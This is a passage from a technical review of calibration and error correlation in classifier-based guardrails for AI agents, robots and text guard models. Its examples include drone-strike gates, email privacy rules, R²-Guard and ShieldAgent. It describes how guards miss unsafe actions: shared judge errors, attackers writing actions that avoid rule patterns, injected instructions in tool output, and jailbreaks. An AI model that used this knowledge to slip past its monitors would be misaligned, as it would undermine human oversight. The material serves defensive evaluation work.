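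Such a contradiction does not prove that either probability is miscalibrated. In an example of Kato's, a predictor assigns an event a probability of 0 or 1 and is always right, but always assigns the event's negation 0.5. If the event happens half the time, both probabilities are calibrated, yet they add up to 0.5 or 1.5 on every input. Some patterns of contradiction do rule out calibration, and Kato uses them to calculate a minimum for the average calibration error over a set of related questions, without labelled cases. In seven pairings of a predictor with a data set, this minimum was between 0.029 and 0.194. Passing the check does not show that a predictor is calibrated, because a predictor whose outputs never contradict each other can still be badly wrong.

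Choosing the label with the highest score can also break calibration, as *Labels in Extremes* points out. Suppose a classifier sees two equally common kinds of image, and an image can show both an ambulance and a bus. It scores "ambulance" at 0.6 on both kinds, but the true rates are 20% on the first and 100% on the second, which average 60%. It scores "bus" at 0.5 on the first and 0.7 on the second, both correct. Each label is therefore calibrated on its own. But a gate that acts on the higher score picks "ambulance" only on the first kind, where that label is right 20% of the time despite its score of 0.6.

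*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that this gap between calibrating each class and calibrating the whole set of probabilities could matter in safety-critical uses, where an unlikely outcome may be the worst one. If a drone's classifier assigns a 90% probability to a person being one type of combatant, the risk of acting on that result depends on whether the other 10% is assigned to another type of combatant or to a medic.

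### How often errors coincide in practice

Where a pair of classifiers falls within the Fréchet range depends on the correlation ρ between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the exact relation, in which p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates:

`P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))`

If two detectors each have a 10% miss rate and their misses have correlation ρ, their joint miss rate is 1% + 9% × ρ. A correlation of only 0.3 raises it from 1% to 3.7%.

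*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports the most directly relevant measurements, from tests of guards on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of those. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% would have got past both, but 5.2% did, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. Yang then paired one of the judges with a layer of 174 fixed text-matching rules that missed 13.4% on its own. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

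This may be because a text pattern and a language model fail on different things, but Yang cautions that not finding a link in the data does not establish independence. The data also included no deliberate attempts to evade the guards. An attacker who knew the patterns could write actions that matched none of them, and would then only have to get past the judge.

A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added to the other layers. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting actions passed to a person as misses. But the extra rules caught nothing that panels of three judges had missed.

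Choosing models from different companies seems to do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on false claims and counted how often two models both accepted the same one. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity with a simple classifier called a probe. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' error rates account for much of the overlap, so choosing a more accurate second model may help more than choosing one from a different family.

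Adding more judges has a similar limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula for the effective number of independent votes among k judges with average correlation φ is

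`k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)`

which gives about 2.2 for this panel. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicted fewer than one, and when they were unanimous they were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of this is probably ambiguity in the sentences. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which those people disagreed.

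A majority vote can even do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. These figures come from multiple-choice questions. On a yes-or-no predicate, two wrong answers are always the same, so the relevant measure for a gate is how often both models are wrong at once. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, so using better models may not make their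 errors independent.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an even higher correlation in forecasting, averaging 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 questions. Part of that correlation is unavoidable because an unexpected outcome causes errors for every forecaster, but the study reports a usual correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Correlated failures also occur in software written by people. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recalls an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who tested programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) finds the same pattern in programs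 written by language models. Voting among three versions achieved 43% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have given, and voting among five achieved 44%. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) rightly notes that redundancy can still help when failures are correlated.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from asking several models the same question, whereas a rule usually combines different questions. It does not establish how often a drone would misidentify a target and miss a hospital in the same scene, which may well depend on whether both predicates come from one camera. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) similarly warns that a robot guardrail built on the same kind of model as the system it monitors can fail along with it. The safest course is to count joint errors on labelled cases from the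 actual deployment, separately for each kind of forbidden case. Until someone has done that, the Fréchet upper bound is the figure to plan with, including when dividing an error allowance among predicates.

### Errors that no threshold can repair

Even with accurate classifiers, a gate can fail if its rules leave out a fact that the decision depends on. Ray built 123 pairs of agent tool calls. Both calls in a pair had the same action and instruction text, but in one the instruction came from the user and in the other it came from untrusted material that a tool had returned. A judge that sees only the action has to give both calls the same score, so it does no better than guessing at any threshold. Ray then showed the judges where each instruction came from and measured how often they gave the unauthorised call, the one based on untrusted material, the higher score, counting a tie as half.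 A model with 7 billion parameters reached 96.7%, but one with 3 billion reached only 56.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Software can often record the source of an instruction, so the better fix is probably to have the rules look it up.

If no rule mentions a hazard, the rules will in effect always miss it. Yang's text-matching rules missed about 6% of the actions they should have blocked in two of the three test collections. They missed 52.9% in the third, which covered cloud identity and other areas the rules were not written for.

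A predicate can also mean one thing to the rule's author and another to the people who labelled the training data. Höltgen observes that even "no rain" involves a choice about how much rain counts and where someone measures it. Suppose the email rule's author wants "personal data" to include "the patient in bed four whose husband runs the bakery", but the labellers were told to look for names, phone numbers and addresses. A judge that scores a message containing this description 0.02 may be perfectly calibrated against their labels, and testing on more of their labels would confirm it. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much, because the score measures a different property from the one in the rule. To find the problem, the rule's author can label a sample and compare the results with the labellers' answers.

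In one of Yang's collections, an independent annotator relabelled 224 cases and disagreed with the original label on 31. The collection excludes those 31, so miss rates measured on the rest provide little information about contested cases. Miss rates also depended on how "review" answers were counted. One judge often answered "review", meaning that a person should decide. Its miss rate was 1.4% if that counted as catching the action and 9.8% if it didn't, and the choice reversed five of the study's conclusions.

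Finally, a fact can become false between the classifier's reading and the gate's action. A classifier may correctly label a road empty from a drone's camera images, with a score of 0.99, but a bus may turn onto the road before the weapon lands. Raising the threshold to 0.999 would not prevent this error. Putting a time limit on each fact and checking it again as close to the action as possible both help. The ethical governor rebuilds its evidence each time the drone proposes an action, which keeps the camera evidence current but does not update an old map.

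The classifier itself can go out of date in the same way. When Yang requested one judge model, the provider served a different version in 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign of the switch was a field naming the model used. An engineer who doesn't log that field could be relying on error rates measured on a different classifier.

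## Reasoning with probabilities instead of true-or-false facts

The gates described so far turn each score into a true-or-false fact before applying any rule. A designer can instead keep the scores as probabilities, calculate the probability that the whole rule holds, and make a single decision at the end.

Suppose a rule blocks an email if it names a patient, describes an illness or gives an address, and the judge scores all three predicates at 0.4. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 treats all three as false and lets the email through. If the facts are independent, the probability that at least one is true is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, so a gate that works with probabilities would probably stop the email. But if the scores all come from one ambiguous phrase, and the three facts are either all true or all false, the probability is only 40%. When the dependence between the facts is unknown, the probability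 can be anywhere from 40% to 100% (the Fréchet bounds).

The same calculation works for any logical rule. The software lists every combination of true and false facts, computes the probability of each, and adds up the probabilities of those that satisfy the rule. Twenty facts have about a million combinations, so practical systems first compile the rule into a more compact form.

### Probabilistic logic shields

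Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, used this method to protect agents that learn by trial and error. Such an agent has a *policy*, π(a | s), which gives the probability that it takes action a in situation s. Neural networks read the sensor data and supply the probabilities of basic facts, such as an obstacle ahead. A program written in ProbLog, a language for probabilistic logic, combines these with safety rules to calculate P(safe | s, a). The shield then multiplies each action's probability by its chance of being safe and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

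`π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) × π(a | s) / P(safe | s)`

The denominator is the average safety of the original policy, Σ P(safe | s, a) × π(a | s) over all actions.

In their example, the probability of an obstacle is 0.8 in front of a car, 0.2 on its left and 0.5 on its right. Accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time, so accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The table adds the assumptions that turning into an obstacle always causes a crash and that braking or doing nothing never does.

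| Action | Original policy | P(safe) | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Turn left | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Turn right | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The shield raises the car's chance of taking a safe action from 52% to 68%. Accelerating is still the most likely action, even though it has a 72% chance of causing a crash. The shield makes dangerous actions less likely without forbidding them, so a guardrail that must block them still needs a threshold on P(safe | s, a).

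Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is never less safe than the original, but they measure safety using the program's own probabilities. If the detector gave the obstacle in front a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.8, accelerating would appear 95.5% safe, and the shield would raise the probability of accelerating from 50% to 56%.

They tested the shield in three simple games, with two versions of each. In two of the games the agent collects stars while avoiding fire, and in the third it drives round a track without touching the grass. They compared it with a conventional shield that rejects unsafe actions outright. The conventional shield needs true-or-false facts, so they rounded its sensor readings. Fire readings of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 became 1, 0, 0 and 0, so a 40% chance of fire counted as no fire.

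With noisy sensors, safety violations averaged 0.33 under the probabilistic shield, 0.55 under the conventional one and 0.78 with no shield, on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the probabilities probably doesn't explain much of this improvement. The gap between the two shields was about the same with perfect sensors (0.34 against 0.58), which leave no uncertainty to discard, and even the "noisy" sensors were more than 99% accurate. Most of the gap came from the driving game, where the sensors don't capture the car's momentum and the conventional shield with perfect sensors did worse than no shield. The probabilistic shield more likely helps by improving training, because it lets the agent learn from the estimated safety of every available action, including those it never tries.

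### Extending the shield to longer actions

The basic shield considers only the next step. In one of the star-collecting games, looking three steps ahead instead of one cut violations from 0.82 to 0.57 but raised the time per evaluation from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds. Looking four steps ahead took 27 seconds per evaluation.

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, avoid this calculation by learning the safety of longer actions from experience. A longer action, or *option*, might be driving to the next intersection. Its safety is the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps:

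`P(safe | s, o) = E[P(safe | s₀, a₀) × P(safe | s₁, a₁) × ...]`

If each of an option's ten steps is 99% safe, the option is about 90% safe. A neural network learns to predict an option's safety. After each step, training moves the network's estimate towards the safety of that step multiplied by the estimated safety of the remaining steps. The shield then reweights options the same way it reweights single actions.

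One test used a simulated city in which the agent had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its last move instead of making its chosen one. Compared with the one-step shield, the new method reduced violations by 75% when it learned the safety estimates during training, and by 98% when it learned them beforehand. But Ascari and colleagues assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with miscalibrated inputs. Multiplying probabilities across steps could magnify calibration errors. If steps reported as 99% safe are really 97% safe, a ten-step option is 74% safe, not the estimated 90%.

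### R²-Guard and ShieldAgent

Kang and Li (2024), in *R²-Guard*, apply similar reasoning to harmful text. Existing classifiers score a prompt for categories such as self-harm, and for being unsafe overall. Rules then connect the categories, for example "self-harm instructions are self-harm" and "self-harm is unsafe". Each rule has a weight w, which the designers fit to data. R²-Guard goes through the combinations of true and false categories and gives each one a value F:

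`F = (probability of the combination, from the scores) × exp(sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies)`

`P(unsafe) = (sum of F where "unsafe" is true) / (sum of F over all combinations)`

Combinations of labels that break heavily weighted rules get a lower probability. Suppose a prompt's overall score is 0.5 and two harm categories each imply "unsafe" with a weight of 2. If both categories score 0, the probability that the prompt is unsafe stays at 0.5. It rises to 0.6 if one category scores 0.4, and to 0.7 if both do. In one of Kang and Li's examples, the rules raise a harmful prompt's score from 0.48 to 0.63, above a threshold of 0.5.

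Kang and Li compared R²-Guard with eight other guards on six data sets, using AUPRC, a measure of how well a guard ranks unsafe prompts above safe ones. R²-Guard averaged 0.869, the best single classifier averaged 0.776, and a guard that takes the highest score from R²-Guard's classifiers averaged 0.816. The last comparison is the most informative because both guards used the same classifiers and differed only in how they combined the scores.

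AUPRC measures ranking, so it doesn't show whether prompts that R²-Guard scores at 0.7 are unsafe 70% of the time. They may not be, because one of the two ways Kang and Li fit the weights uses randomly generated scores and labels a case unsafe whenever any category exceeds 0.5. Weights fitted this way don't depend on how often real prompts are harmful.

Across eight jailbreak attacks, R²-Guard flagged an average of 86% of harmful prompts, compared with 67% for the highest-score method. This test had no safe prompts and used a fixed threshold of 0.5, so a guard that simply gave every prompt a higher score would also have done better.

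*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses weighted rules to guard agents that operate websites, but its tools and models set every fact to true or false before it applies the rules. It extracts these rules from policy documents, such as a ban on deleting confidential data without authorisation. It then uses the rule weights to calculate one probability for the situation with the proposed action and another for the situation without it, and allows the action if the difference is at least a chosen value ε. The weights represent how much each rule matters, not how uncertain the facts are, so ShieldAgent is about as vulnerable to a misread fact as an ordinary threshold gate.

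Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on safe and unsafe sequences of web actions, and the table averages their results over two kinds of attack. They compared it only with prompted language models, not with a plain trained classifier.

| Guard | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given the whole policy | 74.6% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, asked about each rule in turn | 81.8% | 16.6% |
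| GuardAgent, an earlier guard built on a language model | 83.1% | 12.5% |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% |

The version that checked each rule in turn flagged a sequence as soon as any rule appeared broken, so false alarms accumulated across the rules, as they do when conditions are joined with OR. Chen and colleagues did not test ShieldAgent's true-or-false facts with unweighted rules, so it is unclear how much the weights contributed.

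### An overconfident input under both designs

The drone rule permits a strike only if the target is discriminated and no protected site is near. A threshold gate permits the strike if the target score is at least 0.9 and the site score is at most 0.1. A probability gate multiplies the target score by one minus the site score and permits the strike if the result is at least 0.81, the lowest product that can pass the threshold gate.

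Suppose the two facts are independent and the site scores are calibrated, but the target classifier is right only 80% of the time when it gives a score of 0.99.

| Site score | Threshold gate | Probability gate | True chance that the rule allows the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Permits | 0.94, permits | 0.76 |
| 0.15 | Blocks | 0.84, permits | 0.68 |

With a calibrated target score of 0.80, both gates would block both strikes. With the overconfident score, both gates wrongly allow the strike in the first row. In the second row, only the probability gate does, because the inflated target score offsets real doubt about the site. Adding a separate limit for each fact to the threshold on the combined probability would prevent the second error but not the first.

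A probability gate needs scores that are calibrated across their whole range, because its decision can depend even on whether a target score is 0.92 or 0.99.

The probability gate also needs a model of how the facts depend on each other. ProbLog treats basic facts as independent, so engineers have to write any dependence into the program. If fog makes both target and site readings unreliable, the engineers can add fog as a fact and make the other probabilities depend on it. They then need enough data from foggy conditions to estimate those probabilities.

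### The independence assumption in training

*Neurosymbolic* systems combine neural networks with logical rules. Their designers often have no labels for the individual facts, so they train the networks through the rules, using only the correct final answers. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) argues that assuming the facts are independent makes such networks overconfident.

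Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of a traffic light whose red and green lamps can't both be on. If a network gives the lamps independent probabilities r and g, the chance of satisfying this constraint is 1 − r × g. Training pushes that chance towards 1, which it reaches only if r or g is zero. The network therefore has to become certain that one particular lamp is off, even without evidence about which. It can't represent an even chance of "only red" and "only green", because independent probabilities of 0.5 would also give both lamps a 25% chance of being on together. They prove that a similar pressure towards certainty exists for constraints in general.

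*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (Faronius and Dos Martires, 2025) attributes the problem to the training examples instead. The earlier analysis used only examples that satisfied the constraint. In Faronius and Dos Martires's tests, a network with independent outputs trained only on such examples always predicted that both lamps were off, even when both were on. When they added examples that broke the constraint, the network learned to read both lamps almost perfectly. A network that gave a probability to each of the four combinations, and so did not assume independence, also came to favour one answer in their tests.

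Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) reply in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* that this version of the traffic-light task gives the network enough information to identify the facts. They chose a task that doesn't, in which a network sees two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and is told only whether they differ. Reading every 0 as 1 and vice versa gives the same final answers as reading the digits correctly. The network got the final answers right in all 20 training runs, but in 11 of them it had learned to swap the digits, and did so with high confidence.

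The two sets of experiments are compatible. Assuming independence did no harm when the examples and rules determined the facts, but it forced the network to commit to one reading when they didn't. Van Krieken and colleagues also had to change the training objective before a network with joint probabilities would stay uncertain, so dropping the assumption isn't enough by itself.

### Right answers from wrong facts

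The swapped digits are an example of a *reasoning shortcut*, in which a system reaches correct final answers from wrong intermediate concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives an example in which a car has to stop for either a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses the two still stops every time, so testing its decisions won't reveal the problem. If an engineer later adds a rule that lets an ambulance pass a red light, the ambulance might mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive at them.

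A guardrail's gate can make accurate decisions in testing while its predicates are badly miscalibrated. Using probabilities instead of strict logic doesn't solve the problem, because, as *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) points out, softening the rules usually preserves the wrong solutions along with the right one. More examples of the same kind don't help either, since *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that correct final answers aren't, in general, enough to identify the correct concepts.

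The most reliable remedy is to label the concepts themselves. This is expensive, but even a few labels may help a lot. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) describes a network that learns only from the sums of pairs of digits and can classify every pair that adds up to 10 as an 8 and a 2. In principle, one labelled image of each digit is enough to rule out this error.

Designers can also check the rules before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an algorithm that checks whether a set of constraints leaves only the intended reading of the concepts. If other readings remain, a second algorithm adds constraints until it has ruled them all out, in at most as many rounds as there were alternatives. The paper validates the approach in eight benchmark domains, but the check is coNP-complete,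 so it may be impractically slow for large sets of rules.

Without labels or extra rules, the network should at least be uncertain between the readings that fit the data. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) describes two ways to do this. BEARS trains several networks and pushes them towards different readings, while NeSy-DM uses a diffusion model that can represent links between concepts. In the digit task, the network that van Krieken and colleagues trained with joint probabilities got the final answers right and gave each of the two possible readings of a differing pair a probability of 0.5. A gate that received those probabilities could send the case to a person to check, whereas the swapped networks would have given it wrong facts with near certainty.

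## What happens to calibration when the data change

A classifier is calibrated only for a particular population, so its scores can become miscalibrated even if the classifier itself doesn't change. Suppose an engineer calibrates the personal-data judge on a company's email in spring. By autumn the company may have opened a clinic, hired staff who write in another language, or adopted a stricter definition of personal data. Each of these changes causes a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used for calibration and the data the classifier now scores.

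### Changed inputs, changed prevalence and changed meaning

Shifts differ in which probabilities change. In the table, X is a message and Y = 1 means the message contains personal data.

| What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs (*covariate shift*) | P(Y given X), the chance that a given message contains personal data | Staff start writing in another language |
| The prevalence (*label shift*) | P(X given Y), what messages with and without personal data look like | The share of messages with personal data rises from 5% to 50% |
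| The meaning of the label (*conditional shift*) | Possibly everything except P(Y given X) | A new policy counts job titles as personal data |

A change in the mix of inputs can spoil calibration even if every message is as likely to contain personal data as before. Suppose half the messages that the judge scores 0.7 are complaints, 90% of which contain personal data, and half are invoices, 50% of which do. The score is calibrated, because 70% of these messages contain personal data. If invoices come to make up 90% of the messages with that score, only 54% of them will contain personal data, but the judge will still score them 0.7.

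In practice, several changes tend to happen at once. A new clinic would bring unfamiliar vocabulary and more personal data, and perhaps a stricter privacy policy.

### Correcting a score for a new prevalence

A change in prevalence alone has an exact correction. It is easiest to write in odds, where the odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p):

`new odds = old odds × (odds of new prevalence / odds of old prevalence)`

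If a classifier is calibrated on data in which half the cases are true, a score of 0.95 means odds of 19:1 that a case is true. If only one case in twenty is true in deployment, the prevalence odds fall from 1:1 to 1:19. The odds for that score fall by the same factor, to 19 × 1/19 = 1, so a score of 0.95 now means a probability of 0.50.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose the calibration data had 1,000 true cases and 1,000 false ones, and 190 of the true cases and 10 of the false ones scored 0.95. In deployment, 100 of 2,000 cases are true and 1,900 are false. The classifier scores each kind as it did before, so 19% of the true cases and 1% of the false ones score 0.95, which is 19 cases of each kind.

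| Prevalence in use | True probability at a score of 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.83 |
| 5% | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.16 |

If a drone's target classifier had this problem and 5% of the objects it scored were real targets, half of the objects that scored 0.95 would not be targets. An object would need a score of about 0.997 to have a 95% chance of being a target.

For the email rule, the dangerous change is a rise in the prevalence of personal data. Suppose the judge is calibrated where 5% of messages contain personal data, and the threshold is 0.5, so a message scored 0.3 is sent. In a clinic where half the messages contain personal data, a message with the same score is still sent, although the probability that it contains personal data is now 0.89.

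The correction adds the same constant to every logit, which is −2.94 when prevalence falls from 50% to 5%. Temperature scaling can't do this because it always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, and here that score should become 0.05.

Prevalence also affects how to read published test results, because many test sets contain far more harmful material than ordinary traffic does. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general language models and dedicated guards on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items. Its ECE, measured on confidence in the favoured answer, was 0.03 on harmful items, 0.73 on harmless ones and 0.37 overall. If only 5% of items were harmful, but the harmful and harmless items were otherwise unchanged, the overall figure would be about 0.69. OLMo 2 7B instead missed 54% of the harmful items. With 5% harmful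 items, its ECE would fall from 0.13 to below 0.08, although it would still miss the same share of them.

The choice of model can change too. At Hu's error rates, OLMo would make about 120 mistakes on 1,000 items of which 50 are harmful, and the larger Qwen2.5 32B would make about 181. But OLMo would miss 27 of the harmful items and Qwen about four, so Qwen would be the better choice if one miss did as much damage as ten false alarms.

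To use the correction, an engineer needs the new prevalence, which can be estimated directly by labelling a random sample from deployment. Another method needs no labels. It starts with a guess at the prevalence, corrects every score using that guess, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the guesses barely change.

Afrin and Shihab tested the label-free method on language models that judge whether answers are correct. On data they built so that only the prevalence changed, the method reduced the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, while using the true class ratio reduced it to 0.173. But when they moved judges between real tasks, the method gave a worse Brier score than the raw scores did in 49% of cases. The tasks differed in more than prevalence, so the formula's assumption was false. This may also be why detection got worse when *Just Ask Jev* tried a label-free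 correction.

### When the label means something else

The definition of a violation may change while the messages and their scores stay the same. If a company decides on Monday that job titles are personal data, Monday's email looks like Friday's and gets the same scores, but more of it now breaks the rule.

A mismatch can also exist from the start, when a designer uses a classifier built for a different policy. ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, covers only four types of harm. Hu found that it missed 50.2% of harmful items, including most of those in a benchmark that defines harm more broadly. Some of these misses are probably correct under ShieldGemma's policy.

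Majority voting causes a less obvious mismatch. Suppose 60 of 100 people say that a message contains personal data. A calibration set usually records this as "true", so a score close to 1 is treated as correct, although a randomly chosen reviewer would disagree 40% of the time. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) measured the effect using photographs labelled by about 51 people each and sentence pairs labelled by 100 each. For each model, Dogah fitted one temperature to the majority labels and another to the full spread of answers. The second temperature was higher in all nine tests, by a factor of 1.26 to 3.48, so calibrating on majority labels had left the models too confident.

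Using majority labels worsened the Brier score by an average of 0.079 for sentences but only 0.003 for photographs. Deciding whether a message contains personal data is probably more like the sentence task, since it depends on interpretation. However, the models were small, and the score worsened most on a set of sentences that they classified correctly only about half the time.

### Image classifiers under changed inputs

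In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. Classifiers became less accurate and worse calibrated as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling fitted on clean photographs gave a low ECE on other clean photographs but a much higher one under heavy distortion. An *ensemble*, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks, performed best under distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Making a single network larger did not help under medium or heavy distortion.

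Most methods for reading handwritten digits gave confident answers when tested on images of letters, which belonged to none of the known classes.

Some newer image models can become better calibrated when the data change. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer models (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, and on 97 shifted versions of it. On familiar photographs, the newer models were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.038. On a newly collected set of similar photographs, ECE fell by between 0.022 and 0.037 for the newer models and rose by between 0.016 and 0.051 for the older ones.

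The newer models' calibration improved partly because two errors cancelled. Shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, so a model that starts out underconfident moves closer to calibration. Suppose a model is right 86% of the time on familiar data but has an average confidence of 77%. If a shift lowers its accuracy to 77% and doesn't change its confidence, the two averages match. If an engineer had first recalibrated the model to an average confidence of 86%, the same shift would leave it nine points overconfident.

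Hekler and colleagues observed roughly this. Temperature scaling fitted on clean photographs cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 on familiar data, but it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of five levels of distortion and by 0.034 at the fifth. It also worsened ConvNeXt's calibration on a set of especially difficult natural photographs.

The newer models' calibration was not as stable on medical images. When Hekler and colleagues adapted the models to classify skin lesions and then distorted the images, calibration worsened along with accuracy for every design. They suggest that calibration was stable on web photographs because the models had been trained on huge numbers of similar pictures. That training would probably not help in the same way with images from a drone's infrared camera or a factory's X-ray scanner.

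### What helped under real shifts

Blurring photographs is a convenient way to simulate the changes that occur when hospitals buy new scanners or cameras move to new places. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts of this kind. In one task, the scanner, the patients and the prevalence of disease all changed at once.

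Models that started from a *foundation model*, a large network already trained on broad data, were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Ensembles of three models were also better calibrated than their individual members, and recalibrating each member before averaging worked best under shift. For single models, adding pictures unrelated to the task to the calibration set helped. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, about 10% as many as the ordinary calibration images, and these improved calibration even for mammograms and microscope slides.

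The texture photographs probably work by making the fitted correction lower the model's confidence on all images, since a model that grades breast density has no good basis for confidence on a picture of tree bark. This helps when accuracy falls after a shift, but it can make the model underconfident on familiar images. On several tasks, the methods that did best under shift were noticeably worse on familiar data. For ensembles, adding the texture photographs often made calibration worse on both shifted and familiar data.

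An engineer therefore has to decide how much score accuracy to give up in ordinary conditions for protection in unusual ones. When a gate permits an action only on a high score, underconfidence mostly causes wrongful blocks. Underconfidence is riskier in the email rule, where the judge may score a message with personal data below the threshold.

### A test on satellite images

A test on satellite imagery was less encouraging than the newer models' results on web photographs. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders, most of them large pretrained networks. They then added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels of severity.

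On clean images, the encoders' average accuracy was about 84%, and almost all the groups had an ECE below 0.04. Average accuracy fell to 34% at the third level of cloud and 15% at the fifth. ECE at the fifth level ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, nearly always because the classifiers were overconfident. The encoders' ranking by ECE on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking at the third level of cloud, so testing on clean images would not have helped anyone choose the safest encoder.

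None of the three remedies that Lehmann and colleagues tried restored calibration.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images | Under the third level of cloud, average ECE for encoders trained on satellite or aerial images went from 0.400 to 0.403 |
| An ensemble of five classifiers | Partial improvement under moderate cloud, but for one encoder ECE rose by 0.027 under the heaviest |
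| A Gaussian-process classifier, which represents uncertainty about its own fit | ECE roughly halved under heavy cloud, but tripled on clean images (0.036 to 0.108) |

Encoders trained on satellite or aerial images were more overconfident on average than those trained on ordinary photographs in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity. One possible reason is that their internal representation of an image changed less when cloud covered it, so the classifier on top received little information about the cloud. The two groups also differed in design and size, so this explanation is only a hypothesis. The shifts were synthetic, and Lehmann and colleagues did not retrain the encoders. Retraining them might have changed the results.

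Low confidence also stopped identifying the mistakes under heavy corruption, which is a problem for any gate that sends uncertain cases to a person.

### How a guard model's word becomes a probability

Guard models for text usually answer with a word. The guard reads a prompt or a reply and generates "safe" or "unsafe", or in some designs "yes" or "no". Before it generates the word, it assigns a number called a logit to every token in its vocabulary. Software can turn the two relevant logits into a score:

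`P(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))`

If the logit is 4 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe", the score is 0.95. The score depends only on the difference between these two logits, not on any other token. It is the probability of the word "unsafe" relative to "safe", so engineers have to check separately whether it matches how often such texts are really unsafe.

Liu and colleagues made the first broad check of calibration in 2024, with nine guard models and twelve data sets. The guards' average ECE ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% on prompts and from 11.4% to 28.0% on replies. Several guards made most of their predictions with confidence above 90%.

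ECE also depended heavily on which language model had written the reply. The table gives ECE for three guards on replies to jailbreak attacks.

| Guard | Llama 2 | Qwen | Solar | Koala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 10.5% | 23.0% | 49.4% | 27.4% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 12.8% | 3.0% | 30.1% | 16.0% |
| WildGuard | 17.0% | 9.2% | 15.5% | 37.3% |

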